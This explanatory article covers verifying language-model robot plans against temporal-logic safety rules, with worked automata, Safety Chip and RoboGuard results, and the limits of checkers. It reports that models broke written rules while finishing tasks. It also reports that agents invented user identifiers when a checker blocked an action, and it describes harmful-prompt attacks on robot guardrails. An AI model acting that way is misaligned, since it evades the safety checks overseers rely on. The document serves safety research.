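# Checking language-model robot plans with temporal logic

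## Robot plans, propositions and temporal logic

A task plan is a sequence of high-level actions, such as "go to the ward" or "open the cabinet", that a robot carries out to complete an instruction. Since about 2022, many roboticists have used large language models as planners to propose these plans, because the models can interpret everyday requests that nobody programmed the robot to handle. But the models generate likely text, and nothing in that process ensures that a plan obeys the safety rules of the robot's workplace. One response is to write the rules as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and have a program check the plan against them. Most of this research uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists adopted in the 1970s to reason about programs.

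### How a language model plans, and how a fluent plan fails

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, distinguishes robot systems by what the language model supplies. In SayCan, an early system, the model scores each of the robot's skills for relevance to the instruction, and a separate learned function estimates whether the skill can succeed from the robot's current state. In Code as Policies, the model writes a program that calls the robot's perception and control functions. In other systems, the model translates the instruction into a temporal-logic formula, and a conventional algorithm does the planning.

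In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built a typical planning loop as a baseline. The prompt describes the surroundings and lists the available actions. The model writes one action, and a program matches it to an action on the list and appends it to the prompt. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished. The researchers then added between one and five safety rules to the prompt and ran two sets of tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. GPT-4 completed every task in both sets but kept to the rules in only 56% of them. Vague wording doesn't explain the violations, because the rates were similar (54% in one set and 62% in the other) when LTL experts had rephrased the rules precisely. Each prompt also included a worked example with a correct action sequence for the same goal, so the model didn't lack the know-how either. The results show that a model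 can complete a task while breaking its rules, but the percentages don't indicate how current models perform, because the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023.

In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to route a drone through a building under five rules about the order of visits, one of them "Don't visit the black room before the orange room." GPT-4 returned eight steps that covered all seven required rooms, but it put the black room fifth and the orange room seventh. It also sent the drone to both the purple and the blue room after the green one, which another rule forbade. Each step is sensible on its own. The faults are in the order of steps that are some way apart, so a person skimming the plan could easily miss them.

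A language model picks each piece of text according to its probability given the preceding text, and Quartey points out that a high probability is not a proof. The check has to come from something that tracks the whole sequence.

### Propositions, traces and operators

Such a check uses atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the ward". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, note that a proposition can also concern things the robot does not control, such as whether a cup is on a table, since a passer-by may remove it.

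A trace is a record of which propositions are true at each step. Some researchers start a new step whenever a proposition changes value, and others do so at fixed time intervals. For a task plan, the natural choice is one step for the starting situation and one after each action, but this can miss what happens between actions. A robot that walks from the kitchen to the bedroom may cross a hallway that a rule mentions, even though no action in the plan names the hallway. Yang and colleagues therefore also track the propositions between actions.

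LTL adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Logicians first defined these operators for traces that go on forever, which suit an operating system or a patrol robot, but task plans end. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi define next, until, eventually and always for traces with a last position, here called n. Weak until can be defined from the others.

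| Formula | Name | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | i is not the last position, and φ is true at i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every position from i to n |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j from i to n, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at every position from i to n |

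A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

The X in the table is a "strong" next, which is false at the last position of a plan because no next position exists. *LeanLTL* (2025) includes both strong next and a "weak" next, which is true at the last position. If a rule requires the robot to close the cabinet in the step after opening it, a plan that ends right after the robot opens the cabinet breaks the rule under strong next but satisfies it under weak next.

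The other trap is the choice between U (until) and W (weak until). The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to become true at some point. The formula φ W ψ also allows φ to hold until the end of time without ψ ever becoming true, as in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), which takes weak until as a basic operator. Rules of the form "no A before B" normally call for W, since they forbid A until B happens but don't require B to happen. Practice varies, and Yang and colleagues use both operators for such a rule in one paper, with U in a short illustration and W in the full worked example. The choice makes no difference in the drone task, because the drone has to visit the orange room anyway.

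### A hospital robot with two rules

For example, a hospital robot might have to take a drug from a cabinet to a ward. Four propositions are enough to describe the job: *ward* (the robot is in the ward), *signed* (a nurse has signed in), *open* (the cabinet is open) and *delivered* (the nurse has the drug). The hospital imposes two rules.

- Rule 1, the sign-in rule: do not enter the ward before a nurse has signed in. In LTL, ¬ward W signed.
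- Rule 2, the cabinet rule: close the cabinet after opening it. In LTL, G(open → F ¬open).

A program can turn each formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the trace one entry at a time. Some of its states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in one of them.

The automaton for the sign-in rule has three states. It starts in *waiting* and stays there as long as the entries contain neither ward nor signed. An entry that contains signed moves it to *free*, and an entry that contains ward but not signed moves it to *failed*. It never leaves free or failed. Waiting and free are the accepting states.

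Two states are enough for the cabinet rule: *clear*, which is accepting, and *owing*, which is not. Any entry with the cabinet open leads to *owing*, and any entry with it closed leads to *clear*.

Suppose a language model proposes this plan: go to the cabinet, open it, take the drug, go to the ward, and hand over the drug. The plan reads well and delivers the drug. Suppose also that no nurse has signed in.

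| Position | Action | True propositions | Sign-in rule | Cabinet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none | waiting | clear |
| 1 | go to the cabinet | none | waiting | clear |
| 2 | open the cabinet | open | waiting | owing |
| 3 | take the drug | open | waiting | owing |
| 4 | go to the ward | open, ward | failed | owing |
| 5 | hand over the drug | open, ward, delivered | failed | owing |

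The plan breaks both rules. It breaks the sign-in rule at position 4, and the program can report this without reading further. The cabinet automaton enters the owing state at position 2. This is not yet a fault, because any robot that opens a cabinet passes through that state, but it becomes one when the plan ends with the automaton still in it.

If a nurse signs in while the robot is taking the drug, the sign-in automaton moves to the state *free* at position 3 and only the cabinet rule fails. A six-step plan in which the robot closes the cabinet before setting off for the ward then satisfies both rules. The robot cannot make the nurse sign in, so a program that checks the plan in advance has to assume a value for *signed*. A program that follows the execution can read the value from the hospital's system.

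The cabinet rule is also weaker than it looks. Whenever the cabinet is closed, F ¬open is already true, so "open → F ¬open" is equivalent to F ¬open, and the rule reduces to G F ¬open. On an infinite trace, that formula requires the cabinet to be closed infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, G F φ requires only that φ be true at the last position. A robot therefore satisfies Rule 2 even if it leaves the drugs exposed, walks to the ward, talks to the nurse and then comes back to shut the cabinet. The general pattern G(a → F b) does not simplify this way when b is something other than the negation of a. To prevent this behavior, a hospital could add G(open → ¬ward), which forbids the robot to be in the ward while the cabinet is open.

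Tools for infinite traces are common, and a finite plan can be adapted for them by adding an "end" event that repeats forever with every other proposition false. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, report that earlier work wrongly assumed this to be harmless in general. With the cabinet rule, it causes an error. *Open* becomes false once the artificial ending begins, so the tool would treat the cabinet as closed and accept the five-step plan above.

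### Safety rules, obligations and co-safe formulas

Of the two automata, only the sign-in automaton has a state from which it can never reach acceptance. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix as a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can turn into a satisfying one. A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. In the example, positions 0 to 4 form a bad prefix for the sign-in rule, completed by the step "go to the ward". A program that runs the automaton can block that step before the robot takes it.

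The cabinet rule has no bad prefixes, because the robot can always close the cabinet later. Rules of this kind are obligations, though much of the literature calls them liveness properties. De Giacomo and Vardi find that name not quite apt for plans that end, since mathematicians usually reserve it for properties that no finite run can settle. A finished plan does settle an obligation, but only when it stops.

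A checker for task plans therefore needs two tests, and Yang and colleagues use both. While the plan continues, the automaton must be in a state from which it can still reach acceptance. When the planner tries to stop, the automaton must be in an accepting state. In one of their examples, a robot must deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. After the robot shelves the book, the language model tries to end the plan, but the checker rejects the stop because the robot must still visit the television and put some mail on a table. The model extends the plan and tries to stop again. The checker rejects this stop too, because the robot crossed the hallway on its way and another rule then required it to visit a statue.

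A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, meaning a finite beginning after which every continuation satisfies the formula. F delivered is co-safe because once the nurse has the drug, nothing that happens later can change the fact that it was delivered. A simple syntactic test identifies many co-safe formulas. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), in *Synthesis for Robots*, allow "and", "or", next and until, and permit negation only directly in front of a proposition, which excludes G.

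Co-safe formulas are popular in robotics because a finite plan can establish them even under the original, infinite reading of LTL. Under this reading, a finite plan cannot establish a plain prohibition such as Quartey's example G ¬b ("never b"), because b could still occur later. The usual remedy is to limit the prohibition to the task, as in ¬b U (g ∧ ¬b), which requires the robot to reach the goal g and to avoid b up to and including that moment.

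Neither hospital rule is co-safe. If the nurse never comes and the robot stays out of the ward forever, the sign-in rule holds, but no finite part of the run guarantees that it will. The finite-trace reading avoids this problem by evaluating the rule only up to the end of the plan. Many papers mix the two conventions. Wu and colleagues describe their formulas as co-safe, but the formula for their drone task contains G, so it can work only because they evaluate it on finite runs.

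### Deadlines and measured quantities

LTL expresses the order of events but not the time between them. "Eventually" may be two seconds or two hours away, and X refers to the next entry in the trace, however long that takes. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real time and real numbers. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. With times in seconds, G(open → F[0,60] ¬open) requires the robot to close the cabinet within a minute whenever it is open. The deadline also makes this a safety rule, because once the cabinet has stood open for 61 seconds, no later action can make up for it.

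STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures by how much a robot keeps or breaks a rule. If the rule is that the robot must always stay at least half a metre from people, its robustness is the smallest distance over the whole run minus half a metre. A closest approach of 0.7 metres gives 0.2, and one of 0.4 metres gives −0.1. For "eventually", the calculation uses the largest value instead of the smallest. Engineers can search for the motion with the highest robustness, which helps when several motions satisfy the rule or when none does.

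STL is harder to handle computationally than LTL. According to Tumova and colleagues, verifying a system against LTL or constructing behaviour from it is generally decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle the problem, while the same problems are generally not decidable for STL. LTL therefore suits discrete choices of action, such as "open the cabinet", and STL suits the motion that carries them out.

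### Checking a plan and synthesising one

The table for the hospital robot is an instance of checking: someone supplies a plan, and a program decides whether it satisfies the formulas. This is cheap. Once the program has built the automata, it looks up one transition per entry. It does need to predict what each action will change, in order to write the trace before the robot moves, but only for the actions in that one plan. (Model checking, the older and heavier relative, asks whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a formula.)

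Synthesis starts from the formulas and constructs a plan that satisfies them. The standard method, as Tumova and colleagues describe it, combines a model of the robot and its surroundings with the automaton into one large graph. Each node pairs a situation in the world with a state of the automaton, and each edge is an action. Suppose the hospital robot can be in three places, the cabinet can be open or closed, the drug can be in the cabinet, in the gripper or delivered, and the nurse can be signed in or not. That makes 36 situations. The automaton for one rule has three states and the other has two, so the graph has at most 216 nodes. The planner searches from the start for a node where *delivered* is true, the sign-in automaton has not failed and the cabinet automaton is clear. The path to such a node is a correct plan, such as the six-step one above. If the search exhausts the graph without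 reaching such a node, no plan exists in that model. A checker cannot show that a task is infeasible, because it only evaluates the plan it is given.

Realistic graphs are much bigger. In the drone dataset of Wu and colleagues, the automaton alone has an average of 354 states and about 21,000 transitions, and its size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof encodes classical planning in LTL. The formulas require that each action's preconditions hold, that its effects follow, and that everything else stays unchanged, while F goal requires that the goal eventually hold. A plan exists exactly when some trace satisfies all of these formulas.

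A language model can quickly propose a plausible plan without searching the graph, and a checker can then test it with little computation. Unlike synthesis, this combination does not guarantee finding a correct plan whenever one exists. The guarantee from synthesis holds only relative to the formula and the model of the world, so a wrong formula leads to a plan that provably satisfies the formula but is still wrong.

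### Temporal logic in robotics before language models

Pnueli (1977) introduced the approach for computer programs, including concurrent ones. He argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness all reduce to invariance, which means that a property holds throughout the execution and corresponds to G, and eventuality, which corresponds to F.

Three decades later roboticists were generating controllers from such formulas. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, presented a framework that takes a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task written in a fragment of LTL, and automatically produces a controller that guarantees the task. One fragment that became popular for this purpose uses formulas of the form "if the environment behaves like this, the robot will do that". For example, no controller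 can guarantee the hospital robot's delivery under the sign-in rule if the nurse may never come, but one can guarantee it only on the condition that a nurse eventually signs in.

A 2018 review by Kress-Gazit and colleagues sorts synthesis methods into three kinds: those that compute a fixed sequence of actions, those that recompute the sequence as the environment changes, and those that prepare a response to every modelled change in the environment. The review presents synthesis as an alternative to the practice at the time, in which highly trained programmers built complex robot behaviour by joining components by hand and testing the result.

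Synthesis removed that labour, but it required somebody to write the formulas, divide the building into regions, and describe what every action requires and changes. By 2010, interfaces that accepted a restricted, structured English could help with the formulas. Quartey notes that the other steps still took substantial engineering for each new environment. A language model can propose a plan from a sentence and a list of actions, without any of this preparation. Recent systems also use language models to translate ordinary English into LTL or STL, which introduces translation errors.

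## Checking the plan from outside against written rules

The least intrusive way to combine temporal logic with a language model is to leave the planner unchanged and put a checker between it and the robot. The planner can stay a black box, and even if it reasons poorly, the robot will follow the rules as long as the checker stops every step that would break one.

### The case for an independent checker

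An outside checker needs only the planner's proposed actions, so the robot's owner can swap the language model for a newer one, or for a conventional planner, and keep the same rules. Yang and colleagues designed an early example, the Safety Chip, to plug into existing robot systems. If the planner cannot take feedback, the Safety Chip halts the robot before an unsafe step.

A person who knows LTL can also read the rule ¬ward W signed and decide whether the hospital wants it, whereas nobody can tell from a language model's weights whether it will wait for the nurse. Yang and colleagues had industrial certification in mind here, in particular ISO 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic control systems, though they did not try to meet it.

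The checker reaches its verdict by following transitions in an automaton, so no justification from the planner can change it. The Safety Chip uses a language model to explain violations in English, but only after the automaton has found them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, points out that a model asked to criticise its own plans can justify an unsafe plan as well as produce one.

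### From an English rule to a blocked action

To set up the Safety Chip, a person writes the rules in English, one sentence each. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to objects and places, and a program matches each phrase to the closest entry in a list of known objects. The model then translates the sentence into LTL with letters in place of these phrases, and the program replaces the letters with the matched entries. In one illustration, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes a formula about A, B and C, and then ¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer). The matching step replaced "fridge" with "freezer", which may not be what the speaker meant. An LTL expert therefore checks each formula against the original sentence.

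The program joins the approved formulas with "and", since the robot must obey all of them, and builds a single automaton from the result. Each time the planner proposes an action, the program predicts which propositions will change, updates the automaton's state to match, and tests whether the automaton can still reach an accepting state. If it cannot, the program discards the action and prompts the model for another, including a short explanation of the violation.

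In one run, the task is to go to the toilet. The rules require the robot to enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. The model first proposes walking to the bathroom, and the checker rejects this. The model then proposes the living room, which would satisfy the first rule but break the second, so the checker rejects that too. The model's third proposal is the bedroom, and the checker accepts it and the rest of the plan. The robot carries out neither rejected step.

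### What the checker takes for granted

Yang and colleagues say that the checker can detect any violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions and transition model". A truth value function determines whether a proposition such as "the cabinet is open" holds now. This is trivial in a simulator, because the checker can read the positions and states of all objects, but a real robot depends on its sensors. A transition model predicts what will hold after an action.

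Errors in the transition model are easy to overlook. In the ten-rule bookshelf task described earlier, one rule requires the robot to switch on the coffee machine before it picks up the book. The plan that the checker accepted includes a step for touching the machine but none for switching it on, so it can have passed only if the transition model counts a touch as switching the machine on. That may be true of this machine, but the checker would have accepted the plan even if it were false.

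Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, examine a more common case, in which a navigation command leaves out a place along the route, like the hallway mentioned earlier. They wrote 12 plans whose routes crossed a forbidden construction area that no action named. A checker that read only the listed actions accepted all 12. When their program expanded each command into its route on the robot's map, the same checker rejected all 12 and still accepted 14 safe plans. The researchers designed these cases to expose the fault, so the count doesn't show how often it occurs.

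The Safety Chip tracks propositions between actions as well as after them, so it catches violations along the way if it has the robot's route. If the navigation software can choose among several routes, the checker has to test all of them or make the robot follow a safe one.

### Results in a simulated home and on a robot

The VirtualHome experiments covered 20 household tasks, each with one to five rules that the robot could obey and still finish the task. In the Four Room set, the rules covered only visits to four rooms, such as the order of the visits. In the Mobile Manipulation set, they also covered what the robot picked up, opened or switched on, and the prompt listed about 105 objects. GPT-4 did all the planning and translation. A run succeeded if the simulator could execute the plan and the final state matched the goal. It was safe if the robot never entered a state that the automaton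 marks as invalid.

| System | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Mobile Manipulation: success | Mobile Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, experts' wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unreviewed formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-reviewed formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

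The 100% safety rate was almost guaranteed, because the simulator supplied the truth values, experts had approved the formulas, and the definition of a safe run used the same automaton that the checker enforced. The 98% success rate is more informative, because a checker could easily have kept the robot safe by preventing it from finishing any task.

Without expert review, wrong formulas let some violations through and also interfered with the task, so success in the Four Room set fell to 76%. Unexpectedly, the simpler rules had a lower safety rate than the more complex ones, 84% against 94%. The difference may mean very little. All the percentages are even, which would fit 50 runs per set, and in that case there were eight unsafe runs with the simpler rules and three with the more complex ones.

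Yang and colleagues then tested a real robot, the four-legged Spot, in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. They set two tasks and gradually raised the number of rules to ten. The Safety Chip with reviewed formulas reached 98% success and 100% safety. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt also reached 98% success, but only 34% safety. Code as Policies, in which the model writes a program, had 53% success and 55% safety. The two systems without a checker were safe in 75% and 70% of runs with fewer than five rules, but in 0% and 40% with more than five.

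Two tasks are a small sample, and the test left out many of the difficulties of working with real robots, since all the systems had access to the states of the objects and the researchers assumed no mechanical failures. But the decline as the number of rules grew is a good argument for a checker, which still checks the earlier rules when more are added. The Safety Chip also aborted safely in three trials where the rules contradicted the task.

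Newer models follow rules better than GPT-4 did, but the models of 2025 still made mistakes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) covers software agents, which work with databases and other programs instead of a robot body. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-5 followed the temporal rules in that study 83.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.4%, and enforcement raised both to 100%.

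Enforcing rules does not make every planner succeed. In another experiment that Dantas and colleagues review, two open-weight models handled customer transactions under a checker that stopped up to 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of the tasks ended both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked an action, the models tried other ways to proceed, such as inventing user identifiers.

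### How reliable is expert review?

Yang and colleagues ask experts to review formulas rather than write them because of a finding in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). Greenman's team gave short translation exercises to 29 researchers who knew LTL, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers got 28% of the answers wrong when translating English into LTL, and 15% wrong when translating LTL into English. Students got 47% wrong when translating into LTL, and 23% or 24% wrong when translating into English.

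Reading formulas is evidently easier than writing them, but one wrong answer in seven is still a lot for a safety review. The figure probably overstates the risk for ordinary rules, because the exercises came from a pool the team had selected for producing mistakes. A reviewer also has the original sentence, which the participants did not have.

Some of the mistakes involve the operators that safety rules depend on. When writing formulas, people most often left out a G, so a rule meant for the whole run applied only to a single moment. When reading them, many students and two of the researchers confused U with W. The study began after two of the team heard a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the research to finite traces in *Misconceptions in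 Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* and again found mistakes among experts.

The formula for even a short sentence can be hard to review. In the Safety Chip's ten-rule task, "you can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a formula that mentions the hallway 13 times. A formula can also match its sentence exactly and still be weaker than the rule's author wanted. The Safety Chip's translation prompt includes the rule "if you switch on A, you have to switch it off later". Its formula has the same form as the hospital's cabinet rule, so a robot could leave a stove on until the last step of its plan and still satisfy the rule.

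Every new rule needs this attention from someone fluent in LTL, and Dantas and colleagues list the expert effort among the field's open problems. One way to reduce this effort is to start from an institution's existing written rules. *LabGuard* (2026) compiles laboratory rules into a monitor that blocks, for example, a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach.

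### Before the robot moves or while it moves

A program can check a complete plan before the robot starts, or it can check each action just before the robot performs it. An advance check can reject a plan for a fault in its last step, such as the hospital robot leaving the cabinet open, before the robot has done anything. A monitor that checks actions during execution would detect that fault only after the drugs were exposed, and would then depend on the planner to close the door.

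An advance check requires a complete plan, and it has to assume values that a monitor can read, such as whether the nurse has signed in. A monitor has to distinguish faults that the robot can still repair from those it cannot. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) does this with four verdicts: currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. An open cabinet is a current violation because the robot can still close it, while entering the ward before the nurse has signed in is a permanent one.

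*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) presents a way to check farm-robot plans before they run, without an expert. The user describes a mission in English. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan, and another, which does not see the plan, writes an LTL formula for the same request. A tool generates sample traces that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, a model from a different company, checks whether they match the user's request. A model checker then tests whether any path through the plan's if-then branches can violate the formula. If one can, the first Claude instance revises the plan. The system allows ten retries per mission.

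Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each. In 63 of the 70 attempts, the system produced a plan that passed the check and matched the user's intent. Six of the seven failures came from two vaguely worded missions. The original version of one of these, which used exact thresholds such as "less than 30°C" instead of words like "low", had succeeded every time.

Without a reviewed formula, a mismatch between plan and formula does not show which of them is wrong. The system treats the formula as wrong until GPT-5 approves it, and after that it treats the plan as wrong. A match does not prove much by itself either, since two instances of the same model could misread a request in the same way. GPT-5's judgement is the only check against this error.

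The formula also describes only the mission and contains no standing safety rules. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave the field to finish. The models had the field's dimensions, yet a mission with a 300-foot row passed in all five attempts without conflict. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that the system should also verify constraints that apply to every mission. "Never leave the field" is the kind of rule a Safety Chip would enforce.

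Some limits are hard to write down, such as how close a robot may pass to a pedestrian. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from recorded trajectories. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers create bad examples by distorting the good ones, for instance by adding speeding or tailgating. A search program then looks for an STL formula that the originals satisfy and the distorted versions violate, using a language model to propose changes to candidate formulas. The program derived 17 limits that must hold at all times from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. One keeps the robot at least 0.48 metres from obstacles, and another raises the distance to 0.6 metres unless the robot is in a crowd of three or more.

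EvoPlan applies the formula before and during execution. A program tests the path for each action before the robot sets off. If the path violates the formula, the task goes back to the planner. A monitor then evaluates the formula on the measured motion, because pedestrians may move after the program chooses the path. In five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot completed every route and collided once, when a dense group prevented it from finding an acceptable new plan in time. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a similar combination, with a gate that filters commands in advance and a contract that sets conditions for continuing, taking particular actions and aborting.

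The mined formula can also guard navigation programs that were not used to create it, which supports the claim that a checker can work without information about the planner. In 1,839 simulated episodes, it reduced the share that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another. Success rates changed by about one percentage point at most. When the checker vetoes an action, it also picks the alternative with the highest robustness.

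But the guarantee covers only the mined formula, which is a rough guide to danger. In tests by Nukapotula and colleagues, the formula flagged 52% of 1,696 simulated contacts with people. It also raised false alarms in 22% of the periods without contact and rejected 22% of the recordings from which the researchers had derived it. On their physical robot, a simpler distance monitor triggered the new plans, so the mined formula has not yet been shown to work there.

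### The size of the automaton

Following an automaton takes little time, although published figures are scarce. Of six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one had a reported time, milliseconds per rule. Building the automaton can take much longer. The usual construction, which *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) also relies on, first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once and can be exponentially larger than the formula. It then treats each set of these states as one state of a deterministic automaton. Since n states have 2ⁿ subsets, the size of the deterministic automaton is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

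Joining rules with "and" adds to the problem, because ten rules whose automata have three states each can produce a joint automaton with up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Winkler and colleagues note that specifications in business-process monitoring are typically large conjunctions of this sort, and that constructing the automaton often becomes infeasible. They propose progression, which needs no automaton. After each step, a program rewrites the formula to state what remains to be satisfied. The hospital's sign-in rule becomes "true" once the nurse signs in, becomes "false" if the robot enters the ward first, and otherwise stays the same. In their tests on ordinary LTL, progression handled 18% more problems than automata did, and running both methods in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast.

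*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) instead builds a separate automaton for each rule, so ten rules of three states each need only 30 states in total. However, separate automata do not capture how the rules interact. The robot can reach a point where it could still satisfy either of two rules but no longer both. The joint automaton detects this immediately, whereas the separate ones report no permanent violation until the robot breaks one of the rules.

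## Generating rules from the robot's surroundings

The Safety Chip enforces formulas that name particular objects and rooms and that an expert approved before the robot started. This suits a home or a ward that changes little, but a robot that patrols an office park meets people, roadworks and wet floors in places nobody listed beforehand. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a designer cannot write precise rules for such surroundings in advance. A robot may need to behave differently in the same hallway when the hallway is empty, when it is crowded and during an emergency. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, likewise call for guardrails that take context into account.

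The proposed remedy is to write only broad rules in advance, such as "do not harm people", and let a trusted language model work out what they forbid in the current scene. A conventional program could do part of this job. In any building, it can expand the rule "never enter a region that contains a person" into one formula for each person on the map. But it won't know that a wet-floor sign marks dangerous ground unless somebody thought to include such signs in the program. The case for using a language model rests on hazards like this, which people recognise at once but rarely think to list.

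### How RoboGuard gets from a broad rule to a verdict

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built RoboGuard on this idea in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). Before the robot starts, its designer supplies a description of the robot's commands and a list of rules in plain English. The paper's first version used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. While the robot operates, one language model plans in response to the user's requests, and a separate one writes the safety formulas. In the experiments, both models were GPT-4o.

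The rule-writing model receives the robot's world model as a graph in text form. Each node is either a region the robot can drive to or an object, such as a chair or a person. An edge between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and an edge between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

RoboGuard forms its atomic propositions by pairing the robot's commands with entries in this graph. If the only command is "goto" and the graph contains two regions, the propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). These propositions describe the robot's actions, whereas *open* and *ward* in the hospital example described the state of the world. In this style, the hospital's cabinet rule would be G(open(cabinet) → F close(cabinet)). This makes it trivial to translate a plan into a trace, because each command in the plan makes the matching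 proposition true at that step.

The model reasons step by step about each rule in turn and writes the formulas that the rule requires in the current scene. As in the Safety Chip, a program combines the formulas into one automaton, but here the program runs the whole plan through the automaton.

In one of the paper's examples, a person is at a region labeled ground_21. The rule against harming people doesn't mention regions or commands. To apply it, the model has to infer that the robot could hit the person, that it would have to drive to ground_21 to do so, and that the command for this is goto(ground_21). It then writes G(¬goto(ground_21)). If the planner proposes driving to ground_5 and then to ground_21, the first command leaves the automaton in an accepting state, but the second moves it to a failed state, so the verdict is "unsafe" and the robot stays where it is. If the person later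 leaves and the map changes to show this, new formulas can omit the prohibition, and the same plan passes.

The formula forbids more than the rule does, since it would also stop the robot from driving over to hand the person a parcel. But it covers only the "goto" command. This robot's "inspect" command also drives it up to the object it has to look at, so a rule writer that forbids "goto" but not "inspect" leaves the robot another way to reach the person.

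### Keeping the rule writer away from the user

The rule-writing model does not receive the user's prompts, so a user who manipulates the planner into proposing something dangerous cannot also manipulate the rule writer into omitting a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model for this reason. Zuzuárregui and Carpin could not isolate their formula-writing model in this way, because its formula had to describe the user's mission. RoboGuard's formulas describe only what is dangerous in the scene, and the map and the broad rules should be enough to determine that.

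Isolation makes the rule writer's job harder, though. The rule writer has to anticipate every harmful thing the robot could do in the scene without knowing what users will request. It also cannot make an exception when a user has a good reason for one. The first version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* points out that a delivery robot should keep out of a construction site, but a disaster robot looking for victims may need to enter. RoboGuard can allow for this only if the designer describes the robot's role in advance. A firefighter who takes charge of the delivery robot during an emergency could not change its rules by explaining the situation.

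Only the user's words are shut out. The map comes from the robot's sensors, and a wrong map leads to wrong formulas.

RoboGuard also lacks the expert review that the Safety Chip relied on. The designer can read the three broad rules, but nobody approves the formulas before they take effect. A language model writes them while the robot is working and writes new ones as the map changes.

### The whole plan or none of it

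According to the paper's abstract, RoboGuard resolves conflicts between the plan and the safety formulas "while minimally violating user preferences". The 2026 project page for *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* says the resulting plan "maximally follows user preferences", and a survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), makes the same claim. These descriptions suggest a program that edits an unsafe plan and keeps as much of it as possible.

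The published algorithm is simpler. It returns the whole plan if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise returns the safety specification, which contains none of what the user wanted. If that specification consists of prohibitions, the robot can satisfy it by standing still.

The claim holds in a narrow sense. Ravichandran and colleagues adapted an older method for synthesising plans from many requirements with different priorities, and reduced the requirements to two: the safety formulas and the user's plan. The algorithm therefore can't drop only part of the plan. If a user asks for five errands and one crosses a construction site, it rejects all five, which the user would probably not consider minimal. The planner may then propose a better plan that includes the other four, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this.

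### The original experiments

Ravichandran and colleagues used 70 harmful prompts, ten wordings for each of seven behaviours, such as entering a keep-out zone or blocking an emergency exit. They ran each prompt on simulated maps of a laboratory, a floor of an office building and an outdoor office park, for a total of 210 runs per type of attack. They varied the maps by adding and removing regions and objects.

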